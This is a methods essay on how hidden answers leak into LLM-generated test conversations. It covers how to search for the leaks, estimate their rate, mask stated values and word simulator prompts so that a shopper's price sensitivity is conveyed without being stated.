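On the second dataset, OpenDialKG, leaving out leaks by the simulated user changed Recall@10 by less than 5% for every system. Leaving out leaks in the human conversations had a much larger effect, lowering KBRD's score by 42%. The leak rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much leaks distort the scores. On both datasets, many of the successful recommendations came in the first round, before the simulated user had replied, so a good score could reflect the opening conversation more than the system's skill at drawing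 out preferences.

### Copying in human conversations

Earlier tests that used human conversations, without a simulated user, also had correct answers that appeared in the conversation. He, Steck and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders*, examined the standard way of scoring recommenders, which counts any film the human recommender mentions next as a correct answer. In INSPIRED, one of the datasets, films already mentioned in the conversation made up more than 15% of the correct answers. People usually mention a film again to discuss it, not to recommend it.

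He et al. tested what amounts to a matching script, which only copied films from the conversation, starting with the most recent. It beat most of the earlier trained recommenders. When the researchers counted only new films, the number of correct first suggestions fell by more than 60% on average across the models they tested. They then removed the repeated films from the training and test data and retrained the older systems. Large language models with no special training for the task, GPT-4 in particular, now did better than the retrained systems on every dataset.

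A leaked 15% can do this much harm because the clean items are hard. After the repeats were removed, GPT-4's first suggestion was right only about 6% of the time on INSPIRED and 4% on ReDial. In the formula, even a small L, multiplied by a high accuracy on leaked items, can easily add more to the score than a large share of clean items that every model nearly always gets wrong. The same applies to a preference test that asks for an exact level out of ten.

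### What later studies found

Simulated users still leak film titles. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Nair, Wu and Wang, 2026) lists verbatim mentions of films from the user's history as one of three critical problems with current simulators, and its own system summarises those histories without titles. The basic design of iEvaLM also remains in use. In *Re2A* (2026), a system that recommends items visible in a scene, the simulated user has a hidden target and is instructed to keep it private for up to 20 rounds.

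Removing the target's title doesn't always hide the target. Zhu and colleagues noticed that their new simulated user could still name it by accident, for example while listing a favourite director's best films. *Evaluating Scene-based In-Situ Item Labeling for Immersive Conversational Recommendation* (2026) masked every message that named a recommended item, so that the test would not become string matching. In its fashion conversations, recommenders still scored higher when they could read the whole conversation, probably because people went on to discuss the recommended garment in enough detail to identify it. The researchers therefore cut each conversation off before the first mention of the item. The same problem would arise in a shopper test if the conversation continued after the assistant had found a suitable laptop and the shopper explained why the price was right.

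*Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2024) argues that giving a simulated user a fixed target, such as one particular film, turns the conversation into a guessing game, whether or not the title is leaked. The paper proposes simulated users who have no target and discover their preferences as they talk. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, studied nine recommenders with real users and found that recall was a poor guide to their satisfaction. Even a test without leaks can therefore measure something that users care little about.

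## Measuring the leak rate and its effect

Four checks show how much of a score comes from copying. A text search finds the obvious leaks, and reading a sample of the items it didn't flag gives an estimate of the rest. A matching script shows how many questions can be answered by string comparison. Removing the stated values and scoring the tested model again shows how much its score depended on them. The first two checks need only the generated text and the generator's prompts, so a builder can run them before paying to test any model.

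In the worked example below, which is invented, a model has to identify the shopper's price sensitivity, from 1 to 10, in each of 1,000 conversations.

### Searching the text

The same number can appear in many spellings, so the first step is to normalise the text. Put everything in lower case, turn hyphens into spaces and turn number words into digits, so that "Seven-tenths" becomes "7 tenths". Then search each conversation for its own shopper's level. For a shopper at 7, a narrow and a broad pattern might be:

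```
narrow:  \b7 ?(/|out of|of) ?10\b
broad:   \b7\b
```

Here `\b` marks the edge of a word or number, a space followed by `?` is optional, and vertical bars separate alternatives. The narrow pattern matches "7/10", "7 out of 10" and "7 of 10". The broad one matches any 7 that stands alone, but not the 7 in the laptop processor name "Core i7".

| Shopper's text | Leak? | Narrow pattern | Broad pattern |
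|---|---|---|---|
| "On price I'm a seven out of ten." | Yes | Flags it | Flags it |
| "Call me seven-ish on price." | Yes | Misses it | Flags it |
| "I'm about 70 percent driven by price." | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |
| "Could you deliver it after 7 pm?" | No | Ignores it | Flags it |
| "Will it arrive by 7/10?" | No | Flags it | Flags it |

If someone reads the flagged items, the broad pattern is usually the better choice, because a wrong flag takes a few seconds to dismiss, while a missed leak stays in the test. Level 1 is an exception, because after "one" is converted to 1, the broad pattern flags every shopper who writes "I need one with a good screen".

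The search should also cover the scale's labels and the attribute's name, with bare uses of the name counted separately. If the prompt describes the trait in prose, it helps to look for runs of four or more words that appear in both the description and the conversation. If a test offers a choice of responses, those need the same search.

*The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of search on arithmetic. A generator turned an expression such as (A + B) × C into a short word problem, and a second model had to recover the expression from the text. The generator's prompt banned mathematical symbols, and four patterns rejected any text with a plus, multiplication or division sign next to a letter or digit, or a bracket next to a letter. The patterns rejected about 80% of the texts from the smallest generator, Qwen3-0.6B, and 40% from Qwen3-1.7B, but practically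 none from GPT-5 and three other leading models.

The paper reports two gaps in its patterns. They leave out the minus sign because it is also used as a hyphen, so they miss "A - B". They also match brackets only next to letters, so they miss "(5 - 3)". Closing these gaps would catch more leaks but also reject some ordinary prose, the same trade-off as with "7 pm".

The patterns also don't match words such as "plus" and "divided", which a lookup table could turn back into symbols. Suau and colleagues allow these words because they are studying what ordinary language can convey, but the words did make the task easier. When they trained a classifier to predict which attempts would succeed, the share of arithmetic vocabulary in the text was the second most important feature, after the size of the generator. A preference test that bans digits but not number words would have the same weakness.

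Missed leaks also bias the results in a known direction. In the arithmetic study, a rejected text counts as a failure, so a missed leak can only raise the measured accuracy. The paper's main claim is that expressions lose structure when they pass through language, so missed leaks make that claim look weaker than it is. They also raise the score in a preference test, but there the builder usually hopes to report a high score. Suau and colleagues don't extend their argument to the difference between two accuracies, which missed leaks could raise or lower. Missed leaks could also bias a comparison of two tested models in either direction.

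### Reading a sample of the rest

Suppose the search flags 120 of the 1,000 conversations. Someone reads all 120 and confirms 100 leaks. The other 20 mention a delivery time, a date or Windows 7. That leaves 880 unflagged conversations, from which the reader takes a random 200 and finds 10 more leaks. Then

- leaks the search missed: 10/200 × 880 = 44
- all leaks: 100 + 44 = 144
- leak rate: 144/1,000 = 14.4%
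- the search's recall, meaning the share of all leaks that it found: 100/144 = 69%.

Without the sample, the builder would have reported a leak rate of 10%.

These estimates are rough because they depend on only 10 leaks. The 95% confidence interval for the leak rate among unflagged conversations runs from about 2.7% to 9%, or between 24 and 79 missed leaks. The leak rate for the whole test could therefore be from 12% to 18%, and the search's recall from 56% to 81%. A good next step is to add the missed phrasings to the patterns, search again and read a fresh sample. The old sample would make the new patterns look better than they are, because the builder wrote them to catch the leaks found in it.

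Finding no leaks at all doesn't prove that there are none. If 1% of a large test leaks, the chance that 300 random items contain no leak is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049,

or about one in twenty. An empty sample of 300 is therefore still compatible with a leak rate of about 1%, which would be 100 items in a test of 10,000. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the size of the sample, so halving the limit to 0.5% takes 600 items.

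Leaks also tend to cluster, because some prompts cause more of them than others. If a test covers 20 attributes, a random sample of 200 items contains only about ten on each. Finding no leaks in those ten items rules out only leak rates above about 26% for that attribute. A builder who suspects that a particular attribute leaks should sample it separately.

Whoever reads the conversations for leaks also needs the generator's prompts. A judge model can read far more conversations than people can, but people need to check some of its verdicts.

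Reading can also reveal leaks that nobody searched for. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections of court cases, one from India and one from the European Court of Human Rights. The task is to predict which laws apply from the facts of a case. When the researchers read random cases, they found some of the answers in the text. One Indian case description mentions an offence "under Sections 498A, 506B, 324" of the penal code, and two of those three sections are correct answers. A description of a new case, before it reaches a court, would contain only the facts. The researchers blame the automatic construction of both collections, which many other papers use as benchmarks.

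### Running a matching script

The search can look for a specific level, such as 7, because the builder knows the shopper's level. The matching script must not be given that level, so it has to look for any level from 1 to 10 and use the one it finds. It needs patterns that look like a rating, such as "7 out of 10" or "I'm a 7 on price", because the broad pattern would make it read "after 3 pm" as a price sensitivity of 3.

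Suppose the script copies the right level from the 100 confirmed leaks. It guesses on the other 900 conversations and gets 90 right, so it scores 19%. Guessing on all 1,000 would score 10%, and chance rarely shifts that by more than 2 points, so 19% is clear evidence of leakage. A tested model could score higher than the script by copying, because it can also interpret phrases like "seven-ish" and "70 percent". If it copied all 144 leaks and guessed on the rest, it would score 23%.

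A builder should report the script's score next to the tested models' scores, along with the number of items the script settled. If some levels are more common than others, 10% is the wrong baseline. Running the script again with the answers shuffled among the shoppers shows what it would score by chance.

Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, combined a search for leaks with simple baselines in a test for coding agents. Each question describes a real programming situation, such as the error output of a failed test, and the system has to find the files a programmer would need to read next. If the question contained the path of the right file, the task could "collapse into string matching". The researchers therefore searched all 427 items for exact paths, the code of the eventual fix, the fix's identifier and machine-written review notes, and found none. They note that this rules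 out only direct leaks of those kinds.

Word matching still did fairly well. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, placed on average 45% of the right files in its first 20 results. The best result from an embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, was 70%. BM25's score isn't evidence of a leak, because an error message naturally shares words with the code that caused it.

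For a preference test, this suggests running two baselines: the matching script, which looks only for stated levels, and a comparison of all the words in the conversation with those in each response. Unlike the script, the word comparison can score above chance without any leak, for example because a thrifty shopper and a suitable response both use the word "cheaper". But if a tested model does no better than the word comparison, its score is poor evidence that it inferred anything about the shopper.

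### Masking the value and scoring again

The baselines show only how high a model could score by copying. To test whether a particular model copies, the builder removes the stated value from each leaked conversation and asks the model the same questions again.

Suppose the model names the right level in 98% of the leaked conversations and 30% of the clean ones. Its overall score is 0.144 × 98 + 0.856 × 30 = 39.8%, by the formula for mixed tests. When the builder masks the 100 confirmed leaks, the model's accuracy on those conversations falls to 30%, which lowers its overall score by 6.8 points, to 33.0%.

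That is still too high, because the 44 leaks that the search missed are still in the test. If they are as easy to copy as the others, the full effect is the measured drop divided by the search's recall:

6.8 / 0.69 = 9.8 points,

which puts the model's score on a clean test at about 30%. An audit that masked the leaks without estimating recall would have missed almost a third of the inflation.

How much to mask depends on the test. Pawar and colleagues replaced every number in the court cases with a fixed character, because section numbers appear in many formats, such as "302/34" for two sections at once, and a more precise pattern would have missed some. Their method also removed dates and sums of money, which they thought rarely mattered for predicting the law. In a shopper test, it would remove budgets and prices, so it makes more sense to mask only the passages that a reader has confirmed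 as leaks.

A comparison is fair only if every model gets the same masked text. On the Indian cases, the main model from Pawar and colleagues had an F1 score of 0.355, averaged over the laws, against 0.389 for the best published model. They could not tell whether the published models' input included the section numbers, so the gap may not reflect a real difference in ability.

Deleting the value is generally safer than replacing it with a placeholder. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, removed diagnosis words from summaries of hospital cases and then had a simple text classifier predict the diagnosis. It was right 49.1% of the time on the original summaries, 49.5% after deletion and 52.5% when a placeholder marked each missing word. The placeholders probably helped the classifier because they show how often the summary named the diagnosis,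 which varies by illness. The choice made hardly any difference for the two language models tested both ways.

Replacing a shopper's stated level with a placeholder could still leave a cue if, for example, shoppers at 9 or 10 state their level more often than those at 5. Deleting only the number from "On price I'm a 7" leaves an incomplete sentence, so the builder may have to remove the whole sentence, along with any indirect cue in it. Another option is to change the 7 to a 2. If the model's answer also changes to 2, it was relying on the number. That is a sensible response to what the shopper wrote, but it confirms that the item tests whether the model can read a stated level rather than infer an unstated one.

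### Masking in the patent study

*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* contains one of the more thorough masking experiments, and its result looks reassuring at first. The task is to sort patents for assistive technology into 64 categories, such as cochlear implants. The hardest version of the task had only 165 real patents for training, so the researchers generated between 22,000 and 28,000 more texts with each of six language models. The prompts named each text's intended categories, and the synthetic texts mention category names far more often than real patents do.

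Adding the best set of synthetic texts raised the F1 score of the BERT-for-Patents classifier on real patents from 0.120 to 0.702. To test whether category names were responsible, the researchers replaced all of them with a placeholder in both the training texts and the test patents. The classifier then scored 0.654 with the synthetic texts and 0.109 without them, so the gain shrank only from 0.582 to 0.545.

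Two other checks gave similar results. The categories whose names were most overused in the synthetic texts should have improved most if the names had caused the gain, but overuse and improvement were nearly uncorrelated for all six generators (-0.14 to 0.09). After removing six broad categories with ordinary names, such as "Hearing" and "Mobility", the other 58 still showed 96 to 97% of the gain.

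The researchers also generated a new set of texts from prompts that didn't name the categories. The generator still saw three real patents of the right kind as examples. This time the results differed between the two classifiers:

| Classifier | Real patents only | Names in the prompts | No names in the prompts | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-for-Patents | 0.120 | 0.693 | 0.593 | 83% |
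| ModernBERT | 0.314 | 0.622 | 0.417 | 33% |

The paper reports that BERT-for-Patents kept 86% of its gain, but that figure is one score divided by the other, without first subtracting the score for real patents only. ModernBERT's score at first fell to 0.029, which the researchers traced to a numerical fault in their software. The table shows its score after the repair. The researchers think the remaining loss comes from a change in the training texts, not from leakage, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

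When the researchers repeated the 165 real patents until the training set was as large as the one with synthetic texts, BERT-for-Patents scored 0.678. Most of the jump from 0.120 therefore came from the amount of training, and the synthetic texts added only 0.024. Masking the names lowered the score by 0.048, so the names don't explain the whole jump, but they could still explain the small part that is due to synthetic text. Repeating the real patents with the names masked would help to settle the question.

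Even a clean result in the patent study would not show that a preference test is unaffected by leakage, because the study trained on synthetic text and tested on real patents. A classifier that learned to look for category names would do badly on the many real patents that don't contain the right ones. In a preference test, the leaks are in the test itself, so a model that looks for the stated value gets a higher score. Anyone building a preference test therefore has to mask the stated values in it and measure how the scores change, regardless of what masking does to a training set.

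### Hints that survive masking

A small effect from masking shows only that the model didn't depend on the words the builder removed. The details included in the text may still reveal the answer. The hospital study found a large effect of this kind.

Evaluations of medical AI usually start from the records of real patients. A language model rewrites the discharge notes, which doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis, as a description of a newly arrived patient. If the model being evaluated orders a test that the patient never had, a simulator makes up the result, and the simulator is often given the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues used 27,489 emergency admissions to an American hospital to measure how much the rewritten notes and the simulated results each leak the diagnosis.

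The descriptions follow a published method that rejects any summary naming the diagnosis. This filter removed 34.6% of the summaries, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. Four language models then read different versions of the same 1,053 cases and chose the diagnosis from 50 groups.

| What the models read | Correct | Correct with diagnosis words deleted |
|---|---|---|
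| Record made on arrival, plus earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary written from the discharge notes | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Patient history from the discharge notes | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the diagnosis words lowered every score by about 4 points but left the gaps between the rows as large as before. The extra help came from other details, such as black stools, which suggest bleeding in the gut without naming it. When the researchers repeated the test on other patients, using criteria fixed in advance, the advantage of the later texts was slightly smaller but still clear.

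Hindsight explains only part of this gap. The hospital's data contain no notes from the first conversation between doctor and patient, and a good doctor might have asked about the stools on arrival. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Rewriting the arrival record as a similar narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so style explains little of the gap.

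A generator that writes towards a known level can cause the same problem, and neither a search nor masking would reveal it. Detecting it requires a comparison text by a writer who didn't know the answer, such as the arrival record in the hospital study.

Telling the simulator the diagnosis mattered much less. The researchers ran the same simulators with and without the diagnosis, then had classifiers trained on real laboratory results guess the illness from the simulated ones. Providing the diagnosis made the illness at most 1.4 percentage points easier to identify. So a model given the answer doesn't necessarily leak it, at least when its output is a list of laboratory values. The researchers note that free text, such as a scan report, gives a simulator more opportunity to hint at the diagnosis, and a shopper's messages are also free text.

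Real patients often have normal laboratory results where their illness would usually cause abnormal ones. A simulator given the diagnosis and full history changed 61% of these normal results to the typical abnormal ones, compared with 39% when given only the patient's sex and main complaint. In 175 cases where laboratory tests usually settle the diagnosis, giving the simulator the fuller information raised one agent's accuracy by 4 points. This result is exploratory and comes from a small group of cases, but it fits the concern that a generator told to portray a 7 will produce a shopper more consistent than most real ones.

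## Telling the generator not to state the value

The easiest way to lower a leak rate is to change the generator's prompt. Forbidding the generator to state the value isn't reliable on its own. In the personality study by Molchanova and colleagues, some answers disclosed the traits even though the prompt forbade it. Some researchers also suspect that a ban can cause leaks, because it has to name what it forbids. The evidence for this is weaker than its reputation suggests and comes mostly from tasks unlike a preference test. The best-supported prompt forbids the shopper to rate or label themselves and also gives the generator another way to convey a value such as 7.

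### Four ways to word the instruction

| Wording | Line in the shopper's prompt | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ban | "Do not mention the score." | "I'm very price-sensitive" obeys it |
| Category ban | "The shopper never rates or labels themselves." | The generator has no other way to convey a 7 |
| Positive instruction | "Show how much price matters through what the shopper asks, accepts and turns down." | The shopper may talk about nothing but price |
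| Worked example | "For instance, the shopper might ask whether last year's model is cheaper." | The same question turns up in every conversation |

Telling the generator not to state the score leaves unclear what counts as stating it. "Seven-ish" probably does, but "high" may not. Listing forbidden forms doesn't help much, because the list would never be complete, and a ban on the digit 7 would also rule out mentioning a Core i7 processor. Banning a category of statements covers variants nobody thought of, but only if it's the right category. "Say nothing about how much price matters" is too broad, because it would also stop the shopper from objecting to an expensive laptop, which is the kind of cue the test needs.

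A positive instruction gives the generator something to write instead of stating the value. For a score, the most useful behaviours are trade-offs, because they can show degree. A shopper who scores 7 might refuse to pay 150 dollars more for a faster processor but agree to pay 80 more for a battery that lasts all day. A shopper who scores 10 would refuse both, and one who scores 2 might not ask what either upgrade costs.

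A generator can easily follow worked examples, but it can just as easily copy their wording. In the BoolQ experiment, prompts with more real examples produced fewer loaded questions, which suggests using several. It also seems safer to take the examples from a different trait and product. If the generator copies a phrase about quiet dishwashers into a conversation about laptops, the phrase will look odd, but it can't reveal the shopper's level.

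### Simulated users that act out a preference

*PrefIx* tests whether an assistant adapts to the way a user likes to work, for instance by asking for confirmation before every action. It defines 31 preference settings and assigns one to each simulated user, played by GPT-4.1. The prompt forbids the user to describe this preference to the assistant and adds, "DON'T MENTION ANYTHING about your preference explicitly, just act." Li, Chen and colleagues use a similar rule.

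The PrefIx prompt also lists sample behaviours for each setting. A user who wants to confirm every action approves each step individually, while a user who wants no confirmations gets impatient when the assistant stops to ask. A generator can act these out without naming the preference. Other entries only restate the preference, so a generator can hardly act them out except by saying it. For example, a user who wants a brief mention of each tool "likes a short heads-up on which tool will run". Anyone writing such a list for the shopper should check that each entry is something a person could do, such as "asks for the price before anything else", rather than an attitude such as "cares about value".

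Another part of the PrefIx prompt describes the user's task, labels this description as something the user would never say, and forbids the generator to repeat, paraphrase or summarise it. The same instruction would suit a price sensitivity score, which a real shopper would never have seen. PrefIx's experiments compare assistants, not simulator prompts, so they don't show how much any of these instructions helps.

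Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use a more elaborate procedure. Their hidden attributes are preferences that depend on the situation. For example, an amateur astronomer wants instructions for her telescope to include explicit warnings about what not to do. A model first splits each preference into a checklist of up to four yes-or-no questions. After every reply from the assistant, GPT-4o, playing the user, takes these steps:

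1. It judges the reply against each item on the checklist and gives a score from 1 to 10.
2. It picks one item that the reply fails, plus any that the reply satisfies.
3. It plans a short message that hints at those items, for instance by pointing out a fault in the reply or asking a leading question.
4. It writes the message, and ends the conversation if the score was 10.

Complaining about a reply is natural, and each complaint reveals only part of the preference. A checklist for the shopper might include whether the reply offers a cheaper option and justifies every extra cost. If the assistant recommends three premium laptops, the shopper could write, "Is there anything that isn't top of the range?"

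The procedure depends on faulty replies, so Kim and colleagues chose a fairly weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the assistant. They expected it to need more turns to satisfy the shopper, which would produce more hints. All the models they tested then read the same finished conversations. In a live test, a strong model that satisfied the shopper immediately would receive fewer hints than a weak one, so the two would face different tests.

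Two of CUPID's rules could also encourage leaks. The prompt allows the user to hint at an item by paraphrasing it, and in HorizonBench a paraphrase helped the tested models nearly as much as a literal statement. The user's last message must also refer to every item that earlier messages left out, so that the whole preference appears at least once. For example, a shopper's last message might praise the low price, the lack of extras and the well-justified battery upgrade, which more or less states the full checklist.

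Opening messages need their own rule because the user has no reply to complain about yet. Kim and colleagues' generator often mentioned or implied the preference in the user's first request, so they had it write each request twice, first with the preference and then without it, and used the second version. People then checked the data, and the researchers edited about 9% of the test items by hand, in some cases because a preference hadn't come through at all. Kaneko and colleagues also found more disclosures in opening messages than in the session as a whole. In a live test, the simplest rule is for the shopper to start by asking for a laptop and leave price for later.

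*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes the user's reactions into the persona. One persona, a design student called Yining Luo, is tired of comparisons with her successful cousin and wants someone to listen. She gives shorter answers and withdraws if the assistant offers advice, but opens up if it acknowledges the pressure on her. The equivalent for a shopper would be "If the assistant starts with an expensive model, ask what else there is. If it gives a good reason for a higher price, consider it."

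Yining's persona also contains a leak that no instruction to the simulated user can prevent. In the description of her situation, she wants "space to talk about feeling worn down", which is close to her hidden preference. The paper lists only the preference and the reactions as hidden from the model being trained, so the model can apparently read the description.

### Can a ban cause the leak?

Telling a language model not to use a word might make it more likely to use it, since the ban puts that word into the prompt. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more.

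*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile et al., 2024) tested this on chatbots. The prompt told each chatbot to avoid one subject and talk about a related one. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities must not mention American ones. The researchers designed the test conversations to lead to the forbidden subject, and in some the user asked about it directly. GPT-4 judged whether the chatbot's next reply mentioned it.

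| Model | Mentions without the instruction | Mentions with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction slightly increased mentions by the smallest model, had no effect on the larger model in the same family, and cut GPT-4's mentions by more than half. Training on examples of successful avoidance lowered the mention rates of the two OpenHermes models to 17% and 15%. These are old models, and the instruction also told them what to discuss instead, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the ban. Even so, the work that introduced the "Pink Elephant Problem" found that mentions increased in only one weak model, by 3 points.

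In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of the forbidden word instead of generating text. Each of their 5,000 prompts contained a topic, a "do not mention" instruction for a certain word, and then up to 1,024 tokens of filler. In most of the nine open models they tested, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, the word's probability was highest soon after the instruction, especially when the filler was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such rebound.

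Their main measure compares the banned word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after the longest filler. But a word may be more likely simply because it just appeared in the prompt, whatever the prompt said about it. The rebound therefore doesn't show that a prompt with a ban leaks more than the same prompt without one.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compares prompts with and without a ban. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, then added a line to each such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Across 16 answers per prompt, bans failed more often when the word was more probable without the ban. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when that probability was below 0.2, in 21% when it was between 0.4 and 0.6, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher.

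Rana then looked at why bans failed, counting a ban as failed if the forbidden word appeared when the model always chose its most likely next token. This happened for 624 of the prompts.

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Failed bans | Successful bans |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 32.9% | 33.1% |

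Banning a word made it more likely in only about a quarter of the failures, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Negative Constraints Backfire*. In the largest group of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. One in eight successful bans also raised the word's probability, counting any increase, however small. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which corrects several errors in the first.

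Rana suggests banning a whole category, such as all cities, or asking for something else instead, but didn't test either. Both might help when the model uses a word because the ban names it, but they would help less when the model is strongly inclined to use the word anyway. This is probably the case for a generator that has to convey a 7 and has few other ways to do it. Describing what a shopper at 7 does may therefore help more than rewording the ban, though no experiment has compared the two.

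A ban may also do little harm in a preference test because the shopper's prompt already includes the value, as in "price sensitivity: 7/10". Adding "do not mention the score" doesn't repeat the number. In Rana's experiment, by contrast, only the ban put the forbidden word in the prompt. If naming the value makes a leak more likely, the shopper's description has that effect with or without a ban.

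### Bans on a word that is already in the prompt

Holtzman and West (2026) come closer to the shopper's case in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. They gave a model a word, such as "violin", and asked it for a short story. In one version they told the model only "Your word is 'violin'", and in another they told it that the word was secret and that it must not mention it or hint at it. The same model then saw two stories written with different words and had to pick the one written with "violin", so guessing would be right half the time.

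Without the ban, four of five models matched the word to the right story 97 to 100% of the time. The ban lowered that rate by 20 to 27 points for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with or without the ban. No story written under a ban contained the word, though one described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". Holtzman and West count such hints as a failure to keep a secret, but a preference test needs almost exactly this kind of text, which leaves out the word while keeping the idea recognisable.

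When a stronger ban told models to avoid any theme or image connected with the hidden word, most of them wrote stories that suggested its opposite. Claude Opus 4.6, told to hide the word "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over 90. For six of the seven models tested this way, the guesser now picked the wrong story about 70 to 91% of the time. An instruction to avoid anything that might suggest the score could have the same effect, making the generator write a shopper who scores 7 as a big spender. The ban should therefore cover only statements of the score and leave the generator free to write about price.

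In the board game Taboo, a player has to convey a word without using certain others, much as a generator has to convey a value without stating it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models describe the words on 194 Italian Taboo cards. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt raised the share of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions that avoided them and their close relatives from 34% to 91%. With the list, gpt-oss-20b avoided them in 72% of its descriptions when it answered directly and 97% when it reasoned first.

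However, people guessed the right word from only 23% of the descriptions generated with a prompt that listed the forbidden words. The figure was 38% when software blocked those words during generation, and 85 to 95% for descriptions written by other people. There were only eight annotators, so the comparison between methods is rough. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes models overly cautious. A similarly cautious generator might produce a shopper who never mentions price.

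None of these experiments involved a score in a long dialogue. They tested single words and topics, in a one-word answer, a single reply, a description of up to 30 words or a short story. A score has more variants than a word, and a long dialogue gives the generator many chances to state it. If each message has a 2% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that a shopper leaks somewhere in 20 messages is

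1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

A prompt that works 98% of the time on single messages could still spoil a third of the conversations.

### A prompt for the shopper

The prompt below is for a live conversation. It combines the wordings with the best support, but nobody has measured its leak rate.

| Line of the prompt | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Write the messages of a shopper who needs a laptop for college and is chatting with a shop's assistant." | The shopper has a purpose other than displaying a trait. |
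| "Private notes that the shopper has never seen: price sensitivity 7, where 1 means price hardly matters and 10 means it decides nearly everything." | A person can't quote notes they haven't seen. PrefIx treats its task descriptions in a similar way. |
| "This shopper turns down extras with no clear use but will pay a little more for a good reason." | The second half of the sentence distinguishes a 7 from a 10. |
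| "Show this only in what the shopper asks, accepts and turns down. Use at most one sign per message, and often none." | The generator gets another way to convey the score, and the limit keeps price from taking over the conversation. |
| "The shopper never rates or labels themselves, in numbers or in words." | The ban covers "seven-ish" and "very price-sensitive" without repeating the 7. |
| "Prices, budgets, dates and model numbers are fine." | An overcautious generator might otherwise leave out ordinary details. |
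| "In the first message, only ask for help finding a laptop." | Opening messages leaked often in CUPID, and the shopper has nothing to react to yet. |
| "If the assistant asks how much price matters, or suggests a rating, reply with something about this purchase." | A direct question invites a number, or a simple yes to "maybe a 7?" |
| "Example from another conversation: a buyer who dislikes noise asks if a dishwasher can run while a baby sleeps." | The generator sees what a cue looks like but can't copy this one into a conversation about laptops. |
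| "Decide privately which sign to use, if any. Then output only the message, in one or two sentences." | Reasoning first improved compliance in the Taboo experiment. The simulated users in *AcCoRD* also write one or two sentences based on a short private rationale. |

The line about extras has to change with the level, so a ten-level scale needs ten descriptions of behaviour. If the builder can't think of anything that a persona at level 7 would do and one at level 8 wouldn't, the scale has too many levels.

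For the first trial, it makes sense to generate ten conversations at each level instead of a hundred at 7, and to read them all. Four things are worth checking:

- **Statements.** Look for ratings, labels and phrases from the prompt, such as "extras with no clear use". If none of the hundred conversations leaks, the true leak rate could still be about 3%.
- **Position of the leaks.** Leaks in opening messages call for a stricter rule about the first message. Leaks that follow a question from the assistant call for a better example of how to answer it.
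- **Repeated cues.** If nearly every shopper at 7 asks about last year's model, the generator has settled on a formula, and the prompt should describe a wider range of behaviour.
- **Missing or reversed cues.** A shopper at 9 who spends freely, or never reacts to a price, suggests that the ban is too broad.

To test whether a line in the prompt helps, the builder can generate another hundred conversations without it. A sample of this size is large enough to distinguish 14 leaks from 4, but not 6 from 3, so choosing between two fairly good prompts takes many more conversations.

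## Keeping the value away from the model that writes

The prompt for the shopper still contains the number 7, and only instructions keep it out of the conversation. Splitting the work into two steps removes the number from that prompt. A *translation step* first turns the shopper's level into habits, such as buying a refurbished laptop if it is cheap enough. The generator then writes the shopper's messages from those habits without receiving the level, so it cannot copy the number.

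The generator could still write "I'm very price-sensitive" if the habits suggest it, so its prompt should keep the ban on self-labelling. Most of the closest tested systems simulate patients whose hidden attribute is a diagnosis.

### Turning a 7 into three habits

The translation step can be as simple as a table. The figures here are invented.

| Level | Most the shopper would add for an all-day battery | Longest wait for a sale that saves $50 | Smallest discount for accepting a refurbished laptop |
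|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $120 | 3 days | $250 |
| 6 | $100 | 1 week | $200 |
| 7 | $80 | 2 weeks | $150 |
| 8 | $60 | 1 month | $100 |
| 9 | $40 | 2 months | $50 |

For a shopper at 7, the generator's prompt contains three lines:

- You would pay up to 80 dollars more for a battery that lasts all day.
- You would wait up to two weeks for a sale that saves 50 dollars.
- You would buy a refurbished laptop if it cost at least 150 dollars less than a new one.

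The prompt leaves out the level, the name of the scale and the rest of the table. If the assistant suggests a laptop with a better battery for 120 dollars more, the shopper might answer, "That's a lot for a battery. Is there anything in between?"

Amounts of money can separate neighbouring levels that degree words can't. A shopper at 7 accepts a 70-dollar upgrade that a shopper at 8 refuses. The difference shows only if somebody offers an upgrade at about that price. A builder can include such an offer in a conversation written in advance, but in a live test it depends on whether the assistant makes one.

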